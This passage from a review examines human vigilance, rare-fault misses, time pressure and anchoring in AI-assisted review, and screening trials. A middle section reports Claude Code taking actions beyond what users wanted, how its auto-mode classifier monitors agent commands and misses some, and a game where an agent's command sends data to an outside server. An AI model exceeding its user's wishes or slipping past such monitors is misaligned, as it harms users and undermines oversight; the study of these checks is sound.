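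Some experiments have found no effect of rarity. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed rarer types of lesion more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that mammographers missed more cancers in ordinary practice, where cancers are rare, than when the same cancers were common.

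The rarity of each type of fault, as well as the overall fault rate, can affect whether reviewers notice it. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by game players looking for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A benefits reviewer who often finds arithmetic errors might similarly overlook a misapplied law that turns up once in a thousand files.

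### Planting known faults

Researchers have tried many ways of reducing these misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed to remove the effect of rarity, including filming people while they searched and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't yet looked at. Making people wait before they could answer also failed in one study, although Caruso and colleagues cite another in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion. The evidence that a minimum time per case would make people search harder is mixed.

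Adding faults has worked better. A seeded test case is a known error placed in a reviewer's queue. Becker and colleagues tested such cases with 102 students who searched pictures for a letter T among Ls. Each student searched once with a T in 10% of 250 pictures and once with 50 test pictures added, and the order varied between students. For about half of the students, the test pictures all contained a T and were scattered through the task. The others saw the test pictures in a single block, and half of those pictures contained a T. After each test picture, the computer showed where the T was or confirmed that there was none.

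Both arrangements improved detection in the real pictures, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also searched for longer before answering "absent", about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. The scattered test pictures raised the share of pictures containing a target substantially, from 10% to 25%. A later experiment in the series indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain it.

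In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the test pictures contained one letter more often than the other. Detection improved mainly for the more frequent letter. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes resembling that letter but did not inspect more items overall. Deliberately adding arithmetic errors to a queue of rulings may therefore do little to help reviewers notice a wrong citation.

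The increase in false alarms varies between studies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments by Wolfe's group in which the only remedy that raised detection of rare targets, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases didn't improve sensitivity over screening by two people. An office with enough staff might gain as much from two independent readings, although these would take far more reviewer time.

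### Whether watchers are worn out or underoccupied

Psychologists have two main explanations for the vigilance decrement. According to the depleted-resources account, close attention uses up limited mental resources faster than a person can restore them during the watch. If so, harder tasks should produce a steeper decline, and rest should reverse it. According to the understimulation account, so little happens that the mind drifts. If so, more activity should prevent the decline, and a shorter but equally dull shift would help only until the watcher got bored again.

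*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes evidence for both. In an experiment by Harry Jerison, the performance of people who watched three displays at once declined from the first signal, as depletion predicts. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could do some detection tasks almost without effort. Performance on those tasks then stayed steady throughout the watch, and declined only on the tasks that still took effort.

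Experiments by Jack Adams and his colleagues supported the understimulation account. They gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor, any of which might produce a signal, and found little or no decline over several hours. Other researchers found similar benefits from making a task more mentally demanding. But Michel Loeb's group found that this helped only up to a fairly low level of demand, beyond which performance fell and the decline returned. Both accounts may therefore be right, with boredom causing misses in very easy tasks and exhaustion in very hard ones.

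An organisation needs to know whether its operators are bored or overloaded, because the remedies conflict. Extra duties might keep a bored control-room operator alert but would make an overloaded one perform worse. The improvement after ten minutes of manual control doesn't show whether boredom or overload was the problem. The volunteers were hardly idle, since they were already steering and managing fuel, and taking on the engine task gave them more work instead of a rest.

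### Whether the laboratory exaggerates the decline

Critics object that simple laboratory tasks create much of the decline they measure. A participant stares at a meaningless display and waits for a faint, brief signal, with nothing at stake. Operators of real systems usually have several sources of information, varied work and some understanding of what is happening. Adams's results with complex displays support this objection, as does the finding that some of the decline comes from participants sensibly learning how rare signals are.

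Yet Mackworth began with a failure in the field, among trained men whose lives could depend on what they saw. Detection on Adams's displays didn't worsen with time, but people missed a fair number of signals throughout, and a supervisor would still have had to plan for that. In one respect the problem may even be worse outside the laboratory, because people detect rare signals less well than frequent ones. Experimenters need enough signals to count, while a serious fault in a working system may occur once a month.

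The objection is therefore stronger against precise time limits than against the general claim that people miss rare faults. Half an hour is a reasonable estimate of when attention levels off on a simple, uneventful display, but there is little reason to expect the same figure for legal rulings or for software that prompts its user every minute.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, a program made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and can run commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before it does anything that could cause harm. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes in a controlled study. The company published it that August to justify making auto mode the default for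 most individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in the result.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked on an artificial project in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

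The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Using both checks on every command would have stopped 943, just over half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. A reviewer who saw only a few doubtful commands, with time to examine each, might add much more, but the study didn't test that.

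Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop among testers is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor set the position of the dangerous prompt or the length of a session, or whether it assigned longer sessions at random. If testers who clicked quickly saw more prompts, the late group would contain more careless people, and its refusal rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined.

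Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on. If they had kept up their early catch rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Even at the start, they caught a smaller share than the fully exhausted reviewer in Turan's model, who catches 20%.

The artificial setting may explain part of that poor start. Testers were not risking their own files, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Their expertise is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), calls them "paid developers". Someone who rarely uses a command line may not recognise a dangerous command however long they look at it.

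The study gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode, so readers cannot tell whether the testers were unable to recognise danger or unwilling to refuse a prompt. The 89% figure also does not show how much harmless work auto mode would interrupt.

An earlier account of the system, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills that gap. The version it describes blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work inside the company. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The low blocking rate suggests that auto mode interrupts little harmless work, but both figures come from different commands and an older version of the classifier. According to the same account, auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and in August Anthropic still recommended personal review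 of high-stakes changes to working systems.

### Approvals outside the test

Anthropic also reported in its August announcement that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so users could approve 97% of them even if they checked each one carefully. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because they spotted a danger. Still, the difference shows that people who approve almost every command will object when reviewing the direction of a whole task.

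Many users have also set the program to show them fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. In most cases the rule was broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The prompts therefore covered only part of what the program did, however closely people read them.

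To compare harm in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a working system, such as deleting rows from its database. Actions at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level tested.

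Unlike the controlled study, this comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have worked on riskier systems. The safety systems may also have flagged minor incidents more readily in auto mode. Serious incidents would then make up a smaller share of flagged sessions in that mode even if they were just as common overall. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each group or the proportion of all sessions that its systems flagged.

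### Players who expected an attack

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game. Players approve or deny an imaginary coding agent's commands against a timer, knowing that some are malicious. The average player caught 66% of the threats, nearly five times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

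About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many prompts. Players also got a warning and a score, and the game froze for a few seconds after each mistake. The rare-target experiments suggest that all of this should make people more willing to refuse commands. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including a routine deletion of old build files, which they refused 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat and blocked at most a fifth of the safe commands.

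A difference in criterion could account for the whole gap between the two groups. Suppose players blocked a quarter of all safe commands, which would give them a *d′* of about 1.1. Reviewers with the same ability who refused only 1.4% of safe commands would catch about 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the same share as Anthropic's testers. Because the figure of a quarter is assumed, the calculation shows only that the testers may have been as good as the players at recognising danger.

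Some threats were hard to recognise however suspicious players were. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of commands that reached outside the project, for instance to read stored passwords. They approved one command, "npm run analyze", 65% of the time. Its name suggests a routine check of the software, but the project's files determine what it runs, and in the game it sent data to an outside server. The history log just above the prompt showed this, but players would have had to read back through it while being timed.

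The author acknowledges that the game is not an academic study and that real threats are far rarer than those in the game. Players missed fewer threats after their first few commands, then more towards the end of a run. The late rise is weak evidence of fatigue because a run contained only about ten decisions on average. The author suggests players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

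## Experiments on the time to decide and the time to take over

The players of scalex.dev's browser game all worked against a timer, so their results don't show how many more threats they would have caught with more time. To find out, researchers have to vary the time while keeping the cases the same. Several have done so with volunteers who receive advice from an AI system but make the final decision themselves, much as the Nevada referee does. These researchers are mainly concerned with anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Adjusting takes effort, so someone in a hurry may stop adjusting sooner.

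### Ten seconds or twenty-five

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. For each student, the workers saw ten facts, such as past failures and absences, and an AI prediction. They first practised on 15 students and saw the right answers afterwards. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate. In the test, the workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on before the time was up.

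The researchers reversed a correct AI prediction in eight of the 36 test cases. Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The size of the effect is uncertain because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. The researchers estimate the benefit of 15 extra seconds at about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

Extra time didn't help with every error. The paper's figures imply that the AI was also wrong in seven of the 28 cases that the researchers hadn't altered. Participants disagreed with it in only about 10% of these cases, whatever the time limit. Even if every disagreement had been justified, they would have caught only about 40% of the errors. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the participants knew no more than the AI did about these cases. If so, more time couldn't have helped, because it can only let people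 use what they already know.

Longer review can also lead people to reject correct advice. The accuracy of the final decisions is

(share of AI answers that are right × share of those the person accepts) + (share that are wrong × share of those the person corrects)

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and extra time raises the share of wrong answers that people correct from 48% to 67%. Accuracy rises by 1.9 percentage points. But if the extra time also makes people reject an additional 2.1% of the right answers, that gain disappears.

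*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found some evidence that the longer people took over a decision, the more often they rightly kept to their own view when the advice was wrong, but also the more often they rejected good advice. People set their own pace in that analysis, so the link with time may partly reflect how hard the cases were.

Rastogi and colleagues then tested whether people would decide more accurately if they had more time for cases where the AI's confidence was low and less for the others. They divided 479 people into five groups. Two groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of these also saw the confidence level. A third group had about 18 seconds for every case, and a fourth had 10 or 25 seconds at random. The fifth group worked without AI advice and had 25 seconds per case. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all five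 groups, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

The groups differed more when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. In these cases, people without advice were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who had the same 25 seconds but saw the wrong advice. Accuracy was 43.8% among people who had the change in timing and also saw that the AI's confidence was low. This recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the wrong advice. No group saw the confidence level without the change in timing, so the label might have helped just as much on its own.

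People who got more time for doubtful cases, without being told why the time limits changed, agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence predictions than people who had 18 seconds for every case. The researchers suspect that spending longer on the AI's weakest predictions made it seem worse than it was.

### Working against a clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used puzzles that required no outside knowledge. Volunteers chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine earned a full point and the inferior one earned half a point.

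In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw no clock. Others saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed.

| AI advice | Clock | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Faulty recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
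| Shown at the start | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Shown at the start | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after the person's first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after the person's first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When the advice came at the start, time pressure made people follow many more faulty recommendations. Their average score still fell by only three percentage points, partly because half of the faulty recommendations were for acceptable medicines, which earned half a point. The same change in behaviour would do much more harm in a workplace where every faulty recommendation was dangerous.

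Time pressure also lowered scores less for people who had AI advice than for those working alone, who lost 15 percentage points. A hospital that can't give its staff more time may therefore get better decisions by showing them AI advice, even though they will check it less. This depends on the AI being better than a rushed person. Here the AI scored 70% on average, and rushed people scored 51%.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes. They found no clear rise in the share of faulty advice that people followed when the timer was on, possibly because people who had worked with the timer kept up the faster pace after it was switched off. If the same happens at work, reviewers may not immediately return to careful review when their office abolishes a quota.

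People who followed a lot of faulty advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Under time pressure, they scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's answer first and 70% when they had to answer first themselves. The others were about equally accurate in either order, and faster when the AI's answer came first. Swaroop and colleagues found this pattern while exploring their data, so it needs a new test. The pattern suggests that slowing down every reviewer would waste some people's time.

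In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed pathology cases with AI advice, with and without time pressure. The average weight they gave to the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure. This measure counts movement towards both good and bad advice, so the increase doesn't by itself mean that they made more mistakes.

Time pressure can also make people rely on a system less. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023) studied people who made a decision, saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time for the first decision had no consistent effect on reliance, but less time to reconsider usually reduced it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes earlier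 research in which people with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

People in a hurry may keep whichever answer they already have, which is the AI's if it appeared first and their own if they had to decide first. This could explain both sets of results. If so, an office that wants independent review but doesn't have time for long reviews should pay particular attention to whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after making their own decision.

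### Making people wait

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. The first made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The second made them decide before they saw the suggestion, then let them change their answer. The third hid the suggestion unless they clicked a button.

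The researchers analysed the answers of 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With the three designs that prompted thought, the figure was 27%. People who worked without AI found it 49% of the time.

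The prompts therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. They brought no clear gain overall, since people found the right ingredient in 57% of all cases with the prompts and 56% without them. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, so these figures imply that the prompts reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That loss almost cancelled out the gain when the AI was wrong, which is the trade-off in the formula above. The prompts would be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

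Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, but each had few participants. The experiment might have missed a real difference, so it can't show that a 30-second wait is as good as an initial decision. The wait also came before the suggestion, when people could only look at the meal and form their own view. A button that stays grey for 30 seconds after the advice appears would give them the same time, but they would already have seen the advice and could anchor on it. The extra seconds in Rastogi's first experiment came after the advice and still helped, but only when people knew enough to see the mistake.

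The increase in effort and the drop in liking were smaller than the researchers expected. On a five-point scale, people rated the prompted systems as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64) but the task as no more difficult. Their ratings for trust and for willingness to use the system often were slightly lower, but these differences could have been due to chance. However, people tended to do best on the AI's errors with the systems they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its review screen by staff preference could easily choose the one that lets the most errors through.

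The benefits also differed between people. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they said they enjoyed thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, the prompts helped both halves find the right ingredient. But only the half who enjoyed thinking hard more became significantly better at the complete task, which included choosing a good replacement. They were also the ones who liked and trusted the prompted systems less.

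### Deciding before the advice appears

A reviewer who makes a decision before seeing the system's output can compare the output with that decision. People who only adjust recommendations don't seem to recognize which ones are worst. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people who monitored a system's estimates of others' performance changed 64% of the estimates with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest. When they made a change, they also moved the worst estimates by less.

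In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested how the timing of an AI's results affected 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-rays. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's results.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its results from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first. Deciding first didn't take noticeably longer. The average time per X-ray was 191 seconds with immediate results and 189 seconds with a provisional diagnosis, although individuals varied so much that a modest difference might not show up in a group of 19.

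But the radiologists who decided first made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, including about 5% of those where they had initially disagreed with it. They were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to a diagnosis first may have made them surer of it.

On the findings where experts were most likely to agree about the right answer, making a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results raised radiologists' accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Accuracy on all findings was about the same in both groups, at 91% for radiologists who saw the results immediately and 90% for those who decided first. The AI alone scored 94%, so its opinion was usually more accurate than that of a radiologist who ignored it.

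In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite problem, with participants giving up too many correct judgements. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate the probability that a defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. Half rated each case before seeing an AI assessment and half afterwards. In the last of the three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses.

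In that case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the assessment gave the right rating, compared with 37% of those who had. The people who had judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their rating. After this step, only 43% of them were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

Few people adopted the AI's verdict outright. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 agreed with it and 32 gave the right rating, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". They apparently noticed the conflict and compromised. An agency that counted only how often its staff confirmed wrong advice would have recorded 10 of the 42 failures.

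Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI assessments. They removed ambiguous testimony so that the right verdict was obvious. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who had already seen the wrong assessment put it at 28. But once both groups had seen the AI's assessment, only 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three of these cases right.

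The veterinary radiologists may have kept to their diagnoses because they were experts, while Agudo's volunteers were laypeople. The radiologists' screen also returned them to their own diagnosis, which they could change, whereas Agudo's volunteers had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. Making no change therefore meant keeping their own answer in the first experiment and the AI's in the second.

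An initial decision is therefore more useful if the office keeps it and somebody compares it with the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion, with another person or a committee to settle disagreements. This comparison wouldn't catch a mistake that the person and the AI both make. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) uses the term "false confirmation" for this problem, in which an equally wrong AI output reinforces a pathologist's error. Its authors expected the problem to grow under time pressure.

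### When the advice can argue back

The AI in most of these experiments was a simple statistical model or a script the researchers had written. It gave an answer and at most a short reason. Language models can write a convincing case for a wrong answer, and reading it takes time that people might otherwise spend on the evidence.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by a language model's explanation. People took much longer when the explanation was as persuasive as the researchers could make it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The explanations made people follow the AI more, and much of that increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The time results varied widely between people, and the analysis separating right from wrong predictions was exploratory. Still, the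 results show that a longer review can simply mean more time spent reading the system's argument.

A pause can be misleading in the same way. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded how people used a chatbot while solving a quiz. Nine people in groups that relied too heavily on the chatbot paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. Nobody in the groups that relied on it least did this. The researchers interpret the pause as a sign that people were questioning the chatbot's answers. But several heavy users then took their doubts to the chatbot instead of checking another source, and one reported that "it convinced me".

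The study had only nine participants, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Across the experiments, however, time improved people's judgement when they used it to work out an answer from evidence they understood. A delay gives them the chance to do that, but they may instead reread the advice, ask the system for a justification or wait for the button to turn green.

### The time needed to take control

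All these volunteers could leave a case as it was while they thought about it, but a driver whose car hands back control at speed has to think while the car keeps moving. How much warning the driver needs depends on what counts as taking over.

A driving simulator can record to a fraction of a second when a driver's hands reach the wheel, but researchers have to infer when the driver understands what is happening from other behaviour, such as whether they check the mirrors before changing lanes or how smoothly they brake. A driver may grab the wheel almost at once and still not know whether there is a car alongside. Designers who base the warning time on when drivers first touch the wheel would therefore leave out the time needed to understand the situation, which is the part of the takeover that depends most on having enough time.

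The same distinction applies outside cars. An official can acknowledge an alarm within five seconds without knowing what caused it. Bainbridge's operators arrived early to learn the state of the plant, which presumably took much longer than reaching the controls.

Average response times are also a poor guide to how much warning people need to respond safely, because response times usually have a long tail, with some people taking several times longer than others. Among the radiologists in Fogliato's study, who had no deadline, the fastest averaged just over a minute per X-ray and the slowest more than six.

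Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drivers need less than four seconds to regain safe control, and that the times follow a skewed (lognormal) distribution with a spread parameter of 0.6. The average is then 4.8 seconds.

| Warning | Drivers who need longer |
|---|---|
| 4.8 seconds (the average) | 38% |
| 7 seconds | 18% |
| 10 seconds | 6% |
| 16 seconds | 1% |

A warning as long as the average takeover time would be too short for more than a third of drivers. To give 99 in 100 enough time, it would have to be more than three times as long. Real distributions will differ, but the calculation shows how a system could look safe on average and still give many drivers too little time.

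Researchers can learn very little about the slowest drivers from small experiments. If 30 volunteers all take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. To be reasonably confident that it is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 volunteers with no failures. Those volunteers would also have to resemble real users, who may have been sitting idle for an hour and have no reason to expect an alarm. People who come to a laboratory to test a self-driving car are likely to be more alert.

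A longer warning also requires the system to detect problems earlier. At 30 metres a second, a typical motorway speed, a car covers 300 metres in 10 seconds and 480 metres in 16. If its sensors can identify an obstacle only 150 metres ahead, the driver gets at most five seconds' warning. Warning the driver at the first sign of a problem would give them more time but also cause more false alarms.

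Some faults occur without warning, and some drivers will not respond to one because they are asleep or ill. More time to take over does not help in these cases, so the car has to slow down and stop safely by itself.

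## Records from screening, clinics, courts and AI agents at work

People reading mammograms (breast X-rays) can take as long as they need, unlike drivers taking over from a car, who have seconds to act. In England, two readers examine each woman's images, usually in batches of about 35. If attention fades during a batch and both readers follow the same order, they will be least attentive to the same women's images. The CO-OPS trial tested a simple remedy, having the two readers work through the batch in opposite orders.

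Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) ran the trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, at 46 screening centres with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, so that nobody could tell a batch's group from the direction.

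Readers disagreed about 3.43% of women in the opposite-order group and 3.48% in the same-order group, and found cancer in 0.88% and 0.87%, respectively. The researchers had expected more disagreement in the opposite-order group because an alert reader would catch cancers that a less attentive colleague had missed. A third reader or a group would then settle the case.

Earlier records suggested the change might find one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The trial's margin of error runs from one fewer per 5,000 to one more per 2,500, which rules out a gain of that size. Readers didn't follow the planned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which could have hidden a small benefit. At most centres, the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that concealed it.

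### What became of the vigilance decrement

The remedy apparently failed because there was little decline in detection to correct. Readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first, but they called fewer women back for more tests as the batch went on, from 6.4% of cases at the start to 4.6% at the 40th.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but readers often do several in a row. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's records to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. To estimate how many cancers the readers had missed, the researchers also counted those diagnosed within three years of a clear result. As readers read on without a break, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%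 and the average time per case from 74 seconds to 55, but detection did not fall significantly. The researchers recommend letting readers work without interruption and choose their own breaks.

Breaks even lowered readers' accuracy on healthy women at first. After at least eight hours away, readers correctly cleared 95.3% of healthy women in their first 30 cases, compared with 96.5% after the 90th case. After shorter breaks, their starting rate was between these two.

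A modest loss of detection is still possible. The odds of finding a cancer fell by an estimated 0.2% for every five further cases, with a margin of error from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

Signal detection theory predicts that readers who clear more healthy women will also miss more cancers, even if they stay equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue. For example, if a reader who catches 80% of cancers goes from clearing 95.3% of healthy women to clearing 96.5%, the share of cancers caught should fall to about 76%. A fall of that size would fit within the study's margin of error.

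In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and about 610,000 women, described by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the number of cancers found fell by 5% and false recalls fell by 19% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate over 100 cases would be a fall of about 4%, so the two studies' results may differ less than their conclusions. The Norwegian radiologists might also have put difficult cases aside for later, and the study left out missed cancers. The English researchers could check for differences between early and late cases because half of the batches were read in opposite orders.

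Neither study shows what would happen if an employer made people read 200 cases without stopping. The English readers chose when to take breaks, so they could stop when they felt tired. The researchers checked that the pattern held in sessions of every length, which addresses the possibility that faster readers work longer. But that check can't show how the readers who stopped would have performed if they had continued.

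The result was similar in a study of airport baggage screeners. Some screeners worked their usual 20 minutes, while others could work for up to an hour and take a break when they wanted. Both groups detected the same share of the simulated weapons in the images. In the same research, however, detection declined when bags came through at a high rate.

These records weaken the case for applying Mackworth's half-hour limit to people who control their own pace. They fit better with the laboratory finding that people who see few faults start to require more evidence before reporting one. How much harm this does depends on how much evidence they required at first. The English readers recalled women on slight signs of cancer, so they could require more evidence and mostly reduce false alarms. A programmer who already approves almost every command would have fewer false alarms to reduce, so if they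 required more evidence before refusing, the extra commands they approved would be more likely to be ones they should have refused.

Someone who reads scans accurately for two hours at a chosen pace may not stay accurate over a twelve-hour shift. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review article, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. Serious discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also linked more serious discrepancies to longer shifts and heavier workloads. Both studies used existing records, so the results may partly reflect harder cases arriving late in a shift.

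### A score before the reading or an objection after it

*Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and Stinton, 2018) examined more than 800,000 mammograms from the CO-OPS trial and found that, with a second reader, screening detected more cancers and sent fewer women for further tests. A programme that wants to save staff time by dropping some second readings therefore has to choose carefully which ones to drop.

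Sweden's MASAI trial used a risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. An AI system called Transpara rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 before anybody read it. Two radiologists read the 7.2% that scored 10, and one read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, compared 53,043 women randomly assigned to this method with 52,872 assigned to have their mammograms read by two radiologists without AI.

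With AI, the number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, while cancers found rose from 262 to 338. False alarms barely changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The trial didn't measure working time, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

Germany's PRAIM study kept two readers for every mammogram and added AI software. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion. The software also labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the worklist.

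Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tracked the outcomes of these alerts among 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 cases and accepted 1,077. They recalled 541 of those women, and 204 had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, and 12% of all cancers found in the group. Some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may also have marked cancers, which only later diagnoses could reveal.

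| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high risk score before anyone reads the mammogram | A radiologist's "normal" that the AI disputes |
| Who takes the extra look | A second radiologist | The same radiologist |
| Share of mammograms that get it | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Human readings | 44% fewer | Still two per mammogram |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) |
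| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 21 and 19 | 37 and 38 (adjusted) |
| How women came to be in the AI group | At random | Radiologists chose when to use the AI |

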